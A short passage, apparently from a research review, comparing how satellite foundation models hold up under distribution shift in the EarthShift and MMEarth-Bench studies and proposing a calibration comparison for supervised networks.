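Other researchers have included that control when measuring accuracy. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight satellite foundation models on 11 tasks with real changes of place, time, scale or sensor. The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data regardless of pretraining or fine-tuning, and were about as robust as general vision models and fully supervised networks. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) is slightly more favourable, reporting that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data are scarce, although models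 still generalise poorly to new regions. Neither result concerns calibration, but measuring ECE for the supervised networks in *EarthShift* would supply the comparison that Lehmann and colleagues lack.
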